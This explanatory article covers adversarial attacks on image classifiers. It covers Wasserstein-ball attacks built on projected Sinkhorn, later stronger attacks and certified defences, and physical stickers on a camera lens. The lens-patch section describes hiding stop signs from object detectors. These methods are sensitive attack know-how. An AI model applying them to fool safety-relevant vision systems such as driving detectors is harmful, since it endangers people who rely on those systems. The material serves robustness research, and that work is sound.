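# Adversarial attacks beyond Lp norms: Locus Lab's Wasserstein examples and camera stickers

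## Threat models, norm balls and the Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein adversarial examples and adversarial camera stickers are two ways to make an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, give a wrong label. Both come from Zico Kolter's research group at Carnegie Mellon University, which publishes its code as Locus Lab, and from the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence. The two papers appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in June 2019. Most earlier research on fooling classifiers let the attacker make each pixel brighter or darker as long as a mathematical norm of the whole change stayed small, but each of these papers used a different limit.

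*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) limits the total brightness an attacker can move between pixels, weighted by the distance it moves. In *Adversarial camera stickers* (Li, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019), the attacker puts a mostly transparent sticker on the camera lens, and can change pictures only in the ways that a few printed dots in front of the lens can.

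### What the attacker may do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a model get it wrong, though a person would still judge it correctly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early demonstrations on spam filters to 2004. In 2013, two teams independently used gradients to find such inputs for neural networks, and this method made the subject grow. The gradient here gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the model's error would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter, so an attacker who has it knows whether to brighten or darken each pixel.

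No classifier can withstand every change, since an attacker with no limits could paste a photograph of a cat over a photograph of a dog. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without one a proposed defence is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The attacker may want any wrong label or, in a targeted attack, one particular label. The Wasserstein and camera-sticker papers, both from 2019, assume the "white-box" case, in which the attacker has the full model with all its internal numbers.

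A threat model also determines what counts as breaking a defence. Carlini and colleagues hold that if a model's designers claim it withstands one kind of change, fooling it with another kind is useful research but does not disprove the claim. The Wasserstein paper includes attacks on models whose makers had defended them only against norm-bounded changes, so successful attacks on these models show how far that protection extends to Wasserstein attacks without refuting the original guarantee.

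What the attacker is able to change takes the mathematical form of a perturbation set. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, define it informally as the set S(x) of inputs that count as equivalent to the original input x. To attack a classifier h on a picture x with true label y is then to search for

max ℓ(h(x′), y) over all x′ in S(x),

where ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the right answer. The formula stays the same for every threat model in this field. Only S(x) changes, and Wong and Kolter list both Wasserstein balls and films on camera lenses among the alternatives that researchers have tried.

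S(x) is usually an Lp ball, the set of all pictures x + δ where δ has Lp norm at most ε, the ball's radius. For finite p of at least 1, the norm is (Σ|δ_i|^p)^(1/p), so L1 sums the absolute changes to all the pixels and L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. L∞ is the largest absolute change to any one pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an L∞ ball of radius 2/255 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

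The reasoning behind such balls is that a small enough change cannot alter what the picture shows, so it should not alter the label. Carlini and colleagues call this threat model "highly limited" but defend its use because an exact definition lets researchers measure progress. The limitation that concerns Wong and colleagues is that an Lp norm ignores where the pixels are. Shuffling the pixels of two pictures in the same way leaves every Lp distance between them unchanged, even if both end up looking like static.

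### Step, project, repeat

The standard way to search a perturbation set is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from the original picture, or from a random point in the set, and repeats two operations. First comes a step of limited size in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The step may lead out of the set, so the second operation, projection, replaces the result w with the nearest allowed picture:

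proj(w) = the z in S(x) that minimises ‖w − z‖₂².

With an L∞ ball, both operations are trivial. The step adds or subtracts a fixed amount at each pixel, depending on the gradient's sign, and the projection brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the limit. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.50, ε is 0.10 and each step has size 0.04, two upward steps bring the pixel to 0.58. A third brings it to 0.62, and the projection returns it to 0.60. PGD also works with sets other than Lp balls, as long as the projection can be computed, which is the difficulty with the Wasserstein ball.

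PGD can miss adversarial examples. A model's adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs it still labels correctly under a given attack, and a better attack on the same perturbation set may find errors that PGD missed. Accuracy against PGD is therefore an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the worst allowed perturbations, and may be far above it. A certified defence avoids this problem by providing a proof that no allowed change alters the prediction.

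The same search can be used as a defence. In adversarial training, the developer runs PGD on each training picture against the current version of the model, then updates the model on the altered picture with its correct label. Over many rounds, the model learns from the mistakes the attack finds. NIST counts adversarial training among the three classes of defence that have held up, alongside two kinds of certification, but notes two drawbacks. The trained model is usually less accurate on unaltered inputs, and training takes much longer because every update includes an attack. A slow projection lengthens training further because it runs at every PGD step on every picture.

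### The cost of moving brightness

The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least work that turns one heap of earth into another, with work equal to the amount of earth times the distance it travels. For a picture, the earth is pixel mass: each pixel's brightness as a share of the total brightness. Write two greyscale pictures as lists x and y of n non-negative numbers, each list summing to 1. Let C_ij be the cost of moving one unit of mass from pixel i to pixel j. A transport plan Π is an n-by-n table in which the entry Π_ij is the mass that goes from i to j. The distance is

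W(x, y) = min Σ_ij Π_ij C_ij,

where the minimum runs over all tables Π with no negative entries whose rows sum to x and whose columns sum to y. The row condition makes the plan dispose of exactly the mass that each pixel of x holds. The column condition makes exactly the right mass arrive at each pixel of y. Mass that stays where it is sits on the table's diagonal and costs nothing.

In their main experiments, Wong and colleagues set C to the straight-line distance between pixels, so moving one unit of mass to the next pixel in the same row costs 1 and moving it to the next pixel diagonally costs about 1.41. This gives the 1-Wasserstein distance. Raising the cost to a power p gives other Wasserstein distances, which penalise long moves more heavily. In colour images, mass moves only within its own red, green or blue channel. Computing even one distance means solving a large optimisation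 problem. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test collection, has 28 by 28 pixels, so the full transport plan that minimises the total cost has 614,656 entries.

The Wasserstein ball of radius ε around x is the set of pictures whose distance from x is at most ε. Because the picture's total mass is 1, ε = 0.1 lets the attacker move 10% of the mass by one pixel, or 5% by two pixels. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, express the same rule without rescaling the picture, by limiting the mass moved times the distance to ε times the picture's total brightness.

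The Wasserstein ball sets no separate limit on how much any single pixel can change. If a digit's mass is spread evenly over 100 pixels, moving all of one pixel's mass to a dark neighbour gives a Wasserstein distance of only 0.01, but an L∞ distance equal to that pixel's full brightness.

Because of the rescaling, a picture dimmed to a third of its brightness is at distance 0 from the original, since each pixel's share of the total stays the same. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) fixed this flaw in the definition by also requiring that the altered picture have the same total brightness as the original and that every pixel stay between 0 and 1.

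### Six pixels in a row

Wong and colleagues illustrate the contrast between the two kinds of ball with a picture of six pixels, which we can make exact with numbers. A single row with its mass on the left could be (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0). One attacker shifts everything one pixel to the right, which gives (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0). Another spreads the mass evenly, so that all six pixels have the same grey value of 1/6.

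In the shift, the first pixel loses 1/3, the fourth gains 1/3 and the others end up unchanged, so the L∞ distance is 1/3. One transport plan moves three portions of 1/3 by one pixel each, for a total cost of 1. Another moves only the first portion, by three pixels, for the same cost.

In the greying, every pixel changes by 1/6, so the L∞ distance is 1/6. But half of the mass has to move from the left half of the picture to the right half. If each of the three left-hand pixels keeps 1/6 and sends 1/6 three places to the right, the total mass times distance is 3 × 1/6 × 3 = 1.5. No transport plan can have a smaller total, because moving one unit of mass by one pixel shifts the picture's centre of mass by at most one pixel, and the centre has to go from position 2 to position 3.5. By the same argument, the total for the shift, which takes the centre from 2 to 3, is at least 1.

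| Change to the row | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by one pixel | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Grey everywhere | 0.17 | 0.41 | 1 | 1.5 |

L∞ and the Wasserstein distance rank the two changes in opposite order. By L∞, the greying is half the size of the shift, even though the greying wipes out the picture and the shifted row still shows the same three-pixel bar. L2 gives the same ranking as L∞, but L1 ranks them as the Wasserstein distance does here. No Lp norm measures how far brightness moves, which is clearer with a single lit pixel on a dark row. Moving it one place or five gives the same Lp distance for every p, while the Wasserstein distance rises from 1 to 5.

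This is why Wong and colleagues present their ball as a natural way to describe small translations, rotations and distortions, which can be very large in Lp norm. The radius determines which of these changes the ball contains. Shifting a whole greyscale picture by one pixel moves it a Wasserstein distance of 1, as in the row of six, provided that no mass falls off the edge. A ball of radius 0.1, which the paper uses for its best-known result, is too small to contain that shift. It does contain many partial moves, in which a tenth of the mass moves one pixel in various directions, and an attacker can choose the pattern that raises the loss most.

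On MNIST, Wong and colleagues found that Wasserstein perturbations follow the strokes of the digit, whereas L∞ perturbations also speckle the black background. The definition of the Wasserstein distance makes this likely, because a black pixel has no mass to move elsewhere, and moving mass to it from a distant stroke quickly uses up the perturbation budget.

Research on robustness also uses the Wasserstein distance in a second way. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, draw the ball around the probability distribution that generates the data, so whole examples move through the space of possible inputs, rather than brightness moving within one picture. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, train image classifiers against such distributional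 attacks, and Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, devise stronger ones. For finite p, the budget in this distributional setting caps only an average over the data, so the attacker can change one picture heavily and leave the next untouched, whereas the Wasserstein ball of Wong and colleagues gives every picture its own budget.

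## The Wasserstein attack and what later tests changed

PGD needs a projection onto the perturbation set, and for a Wasserstein ball that projection has no simple formula. The pixels share one budget, and how much of it a change uses depends on where the mass came from. Wu (2020), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, notes that even checking whether an image lies in the ball requires solving a large linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints.

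If w is the picture after a gradient step and x is the original, the projection is the picture z that solves

minimise ½‖w − z‖₂² over z and Π, with Π1 = x, Πᵀ1 = z and Σ_ij Π_ij C_ij ≤ ε,

where no entry of the transport plan Π is negative. The plan has to start from x, arrive at z and stay within the budget. Standard solvers can handle this problem, but they are too slow for an attack that needs up to several hundred projections per picture.

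### Projected Sinkhorn

Wong and colleagues made the problem easier by adding the term (1/λ) Σ_ij Π_ij log Π_ij to the quantity they minimise. This entropy regularization favours plans that spread mass over many entries, and its effect is weak when λ is large. Any image that meets the constraints still lies inside the true ball, so the approximation affects only which allowed image the projection returns.

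The benefit is that the best plan now has a simple form. Attach a multiplier to each constraint: α_i for the mass leaving pixel i, β_j for the mass arriving at pixel j, and ψ ≥ 0 for the budget. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

Π_ij = exp(α_i) K_ij exp(β_j), with K_ij = exp(−ψC_ij − 1), and z_j = w_j − β_j/λ.

K is a table of weights that shrink with distance, α rescales its rows and β its columns. For an MNIST digit, 1,569 multipliers now determine all 614,656 entries of the plan. The right multipliers are those that maximise the dual function

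g(α, β, ψ) = −‖β‖₂²/(2λ) − ψε + α·x + β·w − Σ_ij exp(α_i) K_ij exp(β_j).

Projected Sinkhorn maximises g by updating one group of multipliers at a time. It extends the Sinkhorn iteration, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of a table. Marco Cuturi used this iteration in 2013 to approximate Wasserstein distances quickly.

The first update is α = log x − log(K exp β), computed pixel by pixel. It makes row i of the plan sum to x_i, so the plan uses exactly the mass of the original image.

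The β update makes the columns sum to the projected picture. This is harder because z itself depends on β. Let s_j = Σ_i exp(α_i) K_ij, the sum of column j before β rescales it. The condition is then

w_j − β_j/λ = s_j exp(β_j).

Substituting t = λw_j − β_j turns this into t exp(t) = λ s_j exp(λw_j). The Lambert W function is the inverse of t exp(t), so

β_j = λw_j − W(λ s_j exp(λw_j)).

The new pixel value z_j is t/λ.

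No such formula exists for ψ, so the algorithm takes a Newton step, which uses the first and second derivatives of g to estimate where the maximum lies:

ψ ← ψ + (Σ_ij Π_ij C_ij − ε) / Σ_ij Π_ij C_ij².

If the current transport plan exceeds the limit ε, ψ rises and the weights in K fall, most steeply for long moves. If the plan is below the limit, ψ falls, and the algorithm halves the step until ψ would not go negative. The algorithm repeats the three updates until the multipliers converge, and the projected image is w − β/λ.

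Each round still takes time proportional to n², because K has an entry for every pair of pixels. Wong and colleagues therefore let mass move only within a k-by-k square around its starting pixel, which reduces the time to order nk². With the 5-by-5 squares of their main experiments, an MNIST plan has at most 19,600 entries. Projecting a batch of 100 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, took 30 to 40 rounds of about 0.02 seconds each. The restriction seems to have weakened the attack only slightly, since attacks with 7-by-7 squares did about as well, though 3-by-3 squares were too small to break one of the MNIST models.

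### Accuracy under the 2019 attack

For each CIFAR-10 picture, Wong and colleagues started with a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.001 and enlarged it until the model made a mistake or 400 steps had passed. A standard network that was 94.7% accurate on unaltered pictures got a quarter of the pictures wrong at a radius of 0.01, and its accuracy fell to 3% at 0.1.

They also attacked a smaller network with certified protection against L∞ changes of up to 2/255. Its accuracy fell only from 66% to 61% at radius 0.1, although its training had not included Wasserstein attacks. A third network, adversarially trained on Wasserstein examples, had 80.7% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 76% at this radius. They trained it with a 50-step attack that needed less computation. During training, they increased the attack radius from 0.01 to at most 0.38, because a model trained at one fixed radius may fail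 abruptly just beyond it.

Fooling models on MNIST digits took larger changes. The attack fooled a standard model on half of the digits at radius 0.5 and on 94% at radius 1. Turning every pixel fully black or white before classification, a common defence on MNIST, helped only slightly. A model certified against L∞ changes of up to 0.1 lost accuracy more slowly as the radius grew, but its accuracy also reached zero. Only the adversarially trained model's accuracy stayed above zero at every radius tested.

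Two papers in 2020 showed that some of these figures were far above the models' true accuracy.

### Brightness, clipping and the size of the step

Hu and colleagues began with the flaw in the definition that lets an attacker dim a picture without increasing the measured Wasserstein distance. They divided the brightness of every MNIST test picture by 30, and Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained model misclassified 86% of the results. Dividing by 30 dims a white pixel from 255 to about 8, and a person might struggle to read these digits too, so the example is better evidence against the definition than against the model. It also doesn't affect the 2019 accuracy figures, because the original attack rescaled each projected picture to its starting brightness.

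The algorithm itself had a flaw in its use of clipping. After projection, some pixels can be brighter than the maximum of 1, and the 2019 code cut them back to 1. This is harmless in an L∞ attack, but in a Wasserstein attack it removes mass, and the clipped picture can lie outside the Wasserstein ball. The original attack rarely went over budget because it often used less than half of it. With a stronger attack that reached the edge of the ball, Hu and colleagues found that clipping put pictures over budget by 50% on average and sometimes by more than 200%. They made clipping unnecessary by adding the brightness limit to the projection problem as another constraint with its own multiplier. They also started each projection from the multipliers of the previous one, which kept the running time close to the original, at 38 minutes for the MNIST test set instead of 34.

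In each gradient step, Wong and colleagues moved every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Hu and colleagues made the attack stronger by moving pixels in proportion to their gradients and taking much larger steps, changing a single pixel by up to 6% of the picture's total mass. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, at a radius they list as 100, accuracy was 82% under the old attack. Larger steps alone lowered it to 55%, and making the steps proportional as well lowered it to 20%. On MNIST, the two changes together lowered accuracy from 94% to 39%.

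The 20% and the 76% from 2019 were measured within different Wasserstein balls. Hu and colleagues multiply their radii by the number of pixels, so a radius of 100 on a 1,024-pixel image is about 0.1. But they also rescale each colour channel to a total of 1 and add the three distances. Moving a tenth of the mass in every channel by one pixel therefore counts as 0.3 under their measure and 0.1 under Wong and colleagues' measure. If Hu and colleagues applied their formula as written, their radius of 100 is the tighter limit, which makes the 20% a worse result for the model than it appears.

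### Exact projection

Wu and colleagues tested the projection separately from the attack. They took two random lists of 400 numbers, a Wasserstein distance of 0.797 apart, and projected the first onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the second. An exact projection ends on the edge of the ball, at distance 0.5. Projected Sinkhorn ended at 0.267 with strong regularization and at 0.437 with the weakest regularization they could use before numerical errors stopped it. When the ball was large enough to contain the first list already, projected Sinkhorn still moved the list inwards, though an exact projection would have left it unchanged.

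This happens because regularization spreads mass, which encourages exchanges that use up the budget without changing the picture. For example, if 0.05 of the picture's mass moves in each direction between two equally bright neighbouring pixels, the plan uses 0.1 of the budget and the picture stays the same. In a check on 100 MNIST digits with a budget of 0.5, the old attack's pictures were on average only 0.11 away from the originals. Each projection also pulls the picture back towards its starting point, so an attack with small steps hardly makes progress.

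Wu and colleagues searched over transport plans instead of pictures. The column sums of any plan whose rows sum to x form a picture, so the only other constraint is the limit on total transport. To project a plan, they add a penalty for transport. For a given penalty, finding the nearest plan splits into a separate small problem for each row, which sorting solves. They raise the penalty if the resulting plan exceeds the limit and lower it otherwise, halving the range of possible penalties each time. About 15 rounds give a practically exact answer.

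They also built an attack based on the Frank-Wolfe method, which needs no projection. At each step it approximates the loss with a linear function, finds the allowed plan that would raise that function most, and moves part of the way toward that plan. A mixture of two allowed plans is always allowed, so the search never leaves the ball. This attack does use a little entropy regularization to keep the calculation stable. Both attacks end with a repair step that brings pixels back below the maximum brightness without exceeding the budget.

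The table gives the models' accuracy under the old attack, at the best setting Wu and colleagues could run, and under PGD with exact projection. They used 100 images from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The last two rows show the adversarially trained models that Wong and colleagues had released.

| Model | Radius | No attack | Old attack | Exact projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.005 | 94.8% | 65.6% | 3.4% |
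| MNIST, standard | 0.1 | 98.9% | 95.2% | 63.4% |
| ImageNet, standard | 0.005 | 72.0% | 38.1% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.005 | 81.7% | 81.0% | 42.2% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.1 | 97.3% | 93.8% | 1.1% |

On the standard CIFAR-10 model, an attack using exact projection lowers accuracy about as much at radius 0.005 as the 2019 attack did at 0.1, a radius twenty times as large. With the regularization that Wong and colleagues used, the 2019 attack left the model with 85.7% accuracy at radius 0.005.

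The last two rows matter most for the defence. Wu and colleagues use the same budget as the 2019 experiments, so these results bear directly on the 76%. The Frank-Wolfe attack reduced the trained CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 41.2% at radius 0.005. A ball of radius 0.1 contains that smaller ball, so the model's true accuracy at 0.1 can't be higher than 41.2%. More surprisingly, the defended MNIST model did far worse under exact projection at radius 0.1 than the undefended one. Wu and colleagues think the defended model had overfitted to the attack used in its training.

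Adversarial training does help when it uses a good attack. Models that Wu and colleagues trained with Frank-Wolfe kept 56.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.005 and 59.7% on MNIST at radius 0.5, under the strongest of their attacks. Hu and colleagues also retrained a CIFAR-10 model and measured 52% accuracy at their radius of 100. Its accuracy stayed at about 43% from radius 200 to 1,600, which suggests that the attack stalled rather than that the model can withstand a budget eight times larger.

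Neither group reports a new test of the L∞-certified CIFAR-10 model. The 61% figure, which suggested that protection carries over from L∞ balls to Wasserstein balls, therefore comes only from the weak attack.

Wong and colleagues had found that the perturbations follow the shapes in the picture, but this came largely from the approximation. With exact projection, Wu and colleagues' perturbations are sparse and move only a few pixels. When they increased the entropy regularization in their own Frank-Wolfe attack, the shapes came back. Strong regularization makes every pixel share its mass with its neighbours. In an even area these flows cancel out, but at an edge more mass flows from the bright side to the dark side than returns, so the perturbation traces the outline.

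### Why interval bounds fail

A certificate would end this cycle of attack and correction. Many of the certified defences available in 2019 find the lowest and highest value each pixel can take, then calculate the interval of values each unit in the network can reach, layer by layer. If the right label still has the highest score in the worst case, the prediction is safe.

Pixel intervals describe an L∞ ball exactly, but they are nearly useless for a Wasserstein ball. An average CIFAR-10 pixel holds 1/1,024 of its channel's mass, so moving all of it to the next pixel changes the image by a Wasserstein distance of about 0.001. At radius 0.1, the attacker can do this to almost any single pixel, or brighten one with equally little movement by taking mass from its neighbours. Each pixel's interval therefore runs from black to its maximum. But the intervals leave out the limit on total movement,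 so the calculation also has to cover an image in which every pixel is black at once, which no classifier can label correctly.

Wong and colleagues pointed out this obstacle themselves. Part of the method for producing certificates also applied here. One family of defences needs the worst case of a linear function over the ball, and projected Sinkhorn finds it with β held fixed, but the later layers still depended on interval bounds.

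### Certificates from flows

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, got around the obstacle by describing a change to a picture as flows between neighbouring pixels. Each pair of pixels that share a side gets one number, positive or negative, for the mass that crosses between them. A 28-by-28 picture has 1,512 such pairs. Mass that travels three pixels crosses three borders, so it counts three times. The smallest total flow that turns one picture into another equals the Wasserstein distance between them, if distance between pixels is measured in horizontal plus vertical steps. A bound on Wasserstein distance can therefore be treated as a bound on L1 distance between lists of flows, for which certificates already existed.

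The certificate they used is randomized smoothing. The classifier labels thousands of noisy copies of the picture and returns the most common label. A small change to the picture can shift the shares of the vote only a little, so a large enough majority proves that the winner stays the same. Levine and Feizi add random noise to the flows, with standard deviation σ. If a share p of the votes goes to the winning label, the certified radius in the straight-line distance of the 2019 attack is

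ρ = (σ/4) ln(p/(1 − p)).

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, ρ is about 0.011. More noise raises the radius for a given vote but also makes the copies harder to classify. In practice, p is a conservative estimate from 10,000 copies, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

Adding noise to the flows between pixels damages an image less than adding noise to each pixel separately. Brightness that leaves one pixel arrives at a neighboring pixel, so the total brightness of a patch changes only through flows across its border. For a patch k pixels wide, the variance of that total grows with k instead of k².

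Even so, the certified radii are tiny. At the best noise level on MNIST, the smoothed model was 98.0% accurate, and half of the test digits were correctly classified with a certified radius of at least 0.0132. Adding noise to separate pixels instead gave a best median of 0.0062. For a digit with its mass spread over 100 pixels, a radius of 0.0132 covers moving slightly more than one pixel's mass by one pixel. On CIFAR-10, the best median was 0.000223, with 77.6% accuracy. Levine and Feizi count mass over all three colour channels together, so an average pixel in one channel holds about 0.0003 of the total. The median certificate is too small to cover moving that much mass to the next pixel.

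The smoothed MNIST model withstood perturbations from the 2019 attack at radii about a hundred times larger than the certified ones. Levine and Feizi called for better certificates and better attacks, since either could narrow the gap. Given the 2020 results, the weakness of the 2019 attack probably explains a good part of that gap.

Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the random noise with a direct calculation. The step from flows to pixels is affine, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant, and so is the first layer of most image networks. Merging the two into a single layer gives an equivalent network that takes flows as input. An existing verifier for L1 balls can check this network, and any radius it proves also holds for Wasserstein distance.

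The check is stricter than necessary, because nearly all lists of flows produce impossible images with negative pixel values. Wegel and colleagues therefore offer a second version that excludes them. It can certify larger radii, and it gives the exact answer when used with a verifier that always finds a proof where one exists, but it takes more computation. They also used the same switch to flows to build a PGD attack that takes less computation.

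The Wasserstein distance is much easier to work with for one-dimensional signals, because it is the sum of the absolute differences between their running totals and can be computed directly. Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, used this to attack classifiers of heart recordings. Their projection first clips the altered signal to an L∞ ball, then follows the gradient of the distance until the signal is inside the Wasserstein ball. When the L∞ ball was too large, the search often ended at a poor solution and the attack succeeded less often. The attack fooled most of the classifiers at a high rate, and Wasserstein smoothing recovered only some of the lost accuracy.

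## Fooling a classifier with a sticker on the camera lens

The Wasserstein attacker edits an image file and can design a new change for every picture. In the threat model of Li and colleagues, the attacker instead puts a sticker on the camera lens once, and the camera then takes every picture through it. Earlier physical attacks had mostly altered the object in view, for example with stickers on a stop sign or a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle. Those attacks require altering each object separately, but a sticker on the lens affects the image of every keyboard or street sign the camera photographs.

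Putting the sticker on the lens greatly limits the attacker. The attacker can't know the distance or angle from which the camera will see a keyboard, so a single pattern, called a universal perturbation, has to work on all views of it. The optics are even more restrictive. The camera focuses on the scene, not the sticker, so a small opaque dot on the lens appears in the picture as a wide, translucent blur. Li and colleagues found that shrinking the dot below a certain size makes the blur fainter but not narrower, so the attacker can't produce the fine pixel patterns that most digital attacks use.

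### The effect of one dot

Li and colleagues model a dot as a blend between the picture and the dot's colour. If x(i,j) is the original value of a pixel in one colour channel and γ is the dot's value in that channel, the new value is

x′(i,j) = (1 − α(i,j)) · x(i,j) + α(i,j) · γ, with α(i,j) = α_max · exp(−d(i,j)^β).

Here d is the squared distance from the pixel to the dot's centre, divided by r², where r is the dot's effective radius. The opacity α peaks at α_max at the centre, and β sets how sharply it falls off.

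For example, a red dot with γ = 1, α_max = 0.3 and β = 1 might cover grey pixels with a red value of 0.5. At the centre of the dot, the new red value is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65. At distance r, α has fallen to 0.3/e, or about 0.11, and the new value is about 0.555. At distance 2r, it is 0.503, a change nobody would notice.

A common L∞ limit for colour photographs is 8/255, or about 0.031. The change made by the dot is almost five times this limit at the dot's centre, and still exceeds it at distance r. In one of Li and colleagues' illustrations, r is 40 pixels. A dot of that size would exceed the limit over about 16% of an evenly grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

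The sticker is therefore a large change by the L∞ measure. But an L∞ attacker could set each of the picture's 150,528 colour values separately, whereas an attacker with six dots chooses only six positions and six colours. The size of the change also depends on the picture. The blend alters a pixel by α(γ − x), so a red dot strongly affects a dark object but hardly affects a red one.

For several dots, the formula applies once per dot, each time to the result of the previous blend.

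### Fitting the model to real dots

The formula also covers dots that no sticker can produce, such as neon ones, and dots that anyone would notice, such as an opaque disc over the whole picture. If an attacker designed the best pattern on a computer and then tried to make it, the attempt would usually fail. Li and colleagues instead first observed what real dots do, and then searched only among patterns made of such dots.

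They photographed the same scene with and without a single dot in front of the camera. They then adjusted the formula's parameters until the clean photograph, altered digitally, matched the one taken through the dot. They measured the match with structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares local brightness, contrast and structure in two pictures.

Gradient methods alone can't do this fitting. If the guessed dot doesn't overlap the real one, moving it slightly doesn't change the match, so the gradient doesn't show which way to move it. Li and colleagues therefore started from each dot's roughly known position and adjusted one group of parameters at a time.

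After repeating this for 50 dots, the researchers fixed one radius, maximum opacity and falloff for all dots. They also measured how colours change between the design and the camera's view. Of the 50 colours, they kept the ten that most often caused an error when they placed a single dot at random. The resulting perturbation set consists of patterns of up to ten dots, each with a free position and one of the ten colours. The set is fitted to their camera and materials, so a different lens would probably need a new fit.

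### Searching for a pattern

The attacker picks a true class, such as keyboards, and a target class, such as computer mice. Over a collection of keyboard pictures, the search then maximises the sum of

ℓ(h(x′), keyboard) − ℓ(h(x′), mouse),

where h is the classifier and ℓ the loss. The first term rewards patterns that make "keyboard" less likely, and the second rewards those that make "mouse" more likely.

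PGD works badly here because the colours come from a fixed list and the loss has many local peaks as the dots move. Li and colleagues instead used a greedy search over a 45 by 45 grid of positions on the picture. With ten colours, each dot has 20,250 options, and six dots have about 7 × 10²⁵ combinations. The search tries every option for one dot while the others stay fixed, keeps the best, and moves on to the next dot, repeating the cycle until the loss stops rising. One round for six dots takes 121,500 trials. After the search, gradient steps fine-tune the positions. As with PGD, this method can miss the best pattern, so stronger stickers may exist.

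### Results on ImageNet photographs

All the experiments were white-box attacks on one classifier, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In the digital tests, Li and colleagues applied the fitted dot model to ImageNet test photographs without making a sticker. These are the results with six dots:

| True class → target | Correct, no attack | Correct, attacked | Target label | Other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
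| Keyboard → mouse | 85% | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| Street sign → guitar pick | 64% | 32% | 34% | 34% |
| Street sign → 50 targets (average) | 64% | 18% | 33% | 49% |
| 50 classes → 50 targets (average) | 74% | 42% | 31% | 27% |

Without the attack, the classifier gave the target label 0% of the time in every row.

Adding dots made the attack more effective. In the keyboard-to-mouse attack, the targeted fooling rate rose from 27.9% with one dot to 38.2% with seven and 49.6% with ten, so one dot achieved more than half the rate of ten. The paper's abstract gives the 49.6% as its example of a physically realizable attack, but that result comes from a digital test on one pair of classes, with four more dots than any sticker used in the physical tests. Li and colleagues limited the real stickers to six dots to keep them inconspicuous.

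The researchers also ran the attack without the physical restrictions, leaving the dots' radius, opacity and colour free. The classifier then labelled 83% of street signs as "projector", but some of the dots were opaque enough to notice and the bright colours were impossible to print. The realistic attack on street signs had an average success rate of 33%, so an evaluation that skipped the fitting step could have greatly overstated the danger.

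### Results through a real lens

For the physical tests, Li and colleagues put six-dot stickers on a camera and filmed objects from many angles and distances. Each of the five videos has 1,000 frames, and the classifier labelled every frame separately.

| Object | Target | Correct | Target label | Other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Mouse | 27.1% | 54.8% | 18.1% |
| Keyboard | Space bar | 32.0% | 52.2% | 15.8% |
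| Street sign | Guitar pick | 19.4% | 60.5% | 20.1% |
| Street sign | Envelope | 22.2% | 52.5% | 25.3% |
| Coffee mug | Candle | 33.0% | 42.7% | 24.3% |
| Average | | 26.7% | 52.5% | 20.7% |

Surprisingly, the attack did better through a real lens than on a computer. For keyboard to mouse, it worked on 55% of video frames but 36% of photographs. The most likely reason is that the two tests measure different things. ImageNet has many different keyboards, while a video shows the same object in neighbouring frames that are nearly identical. The 5,000 frames cover only three kinds of object, so one that happened to be easy to misclassify would raise the average a lot.

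The table also has no row for the same objects filmed without a sticker. ResNet-50 misclassifies 36% of ordinary street-sign photographs, and unusual angles make classifiers worse, so the sticker did not cause all of the errors. Li and colleagues answer that random disturbances would not produce the target label in most frames. This argument is convincing for the guitar pick but weaker for the space bar, since every keyboard has one and a classifier might give that label to a close view even without the sticker.

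They didn't test whether a sticker made for one classifier fools another. They also didn't test whether people notice the dots, though they expected most viewers to mistake them for dust.

### Later attacks on the optical path

In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) attacked object detectors, which find and label many things in one picture. Detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because they evaluate thousands of candidate boxes. The patch also had to hide every stop sign while the detector went on finding cars, people and traffic lights. They searched for a patch of eight blurred ovals, penalising both confident detections of stop signs and any change in confidence about other objects.

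"The Translucent Patch" includes a control that the 2019 paper lacks, a patch with the same number of ovals but with random positions and colours. In tests with a webcam filming driving videos on a screen, the detector missed 42.27% of stop signs with the optimised patch on the lens and 20.57% with the random one, so nearly half of the effect came from having blurs on the lens at all. The detector missed other objects at about the same rate with either patch (21.54% optimised, 19.27% random), so the optimisation did single out stop signs.

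The patch also worked on models that Zolfi and colleagues had not used to design it. In digital tests, average precision on stop signs, which reflects both missed signs and false alarms, fell from 94% to 55% on Faster R-CNN and from 82% to 57% on YOLOv2. An attacker may therefore not need the exact model that the target system uses.

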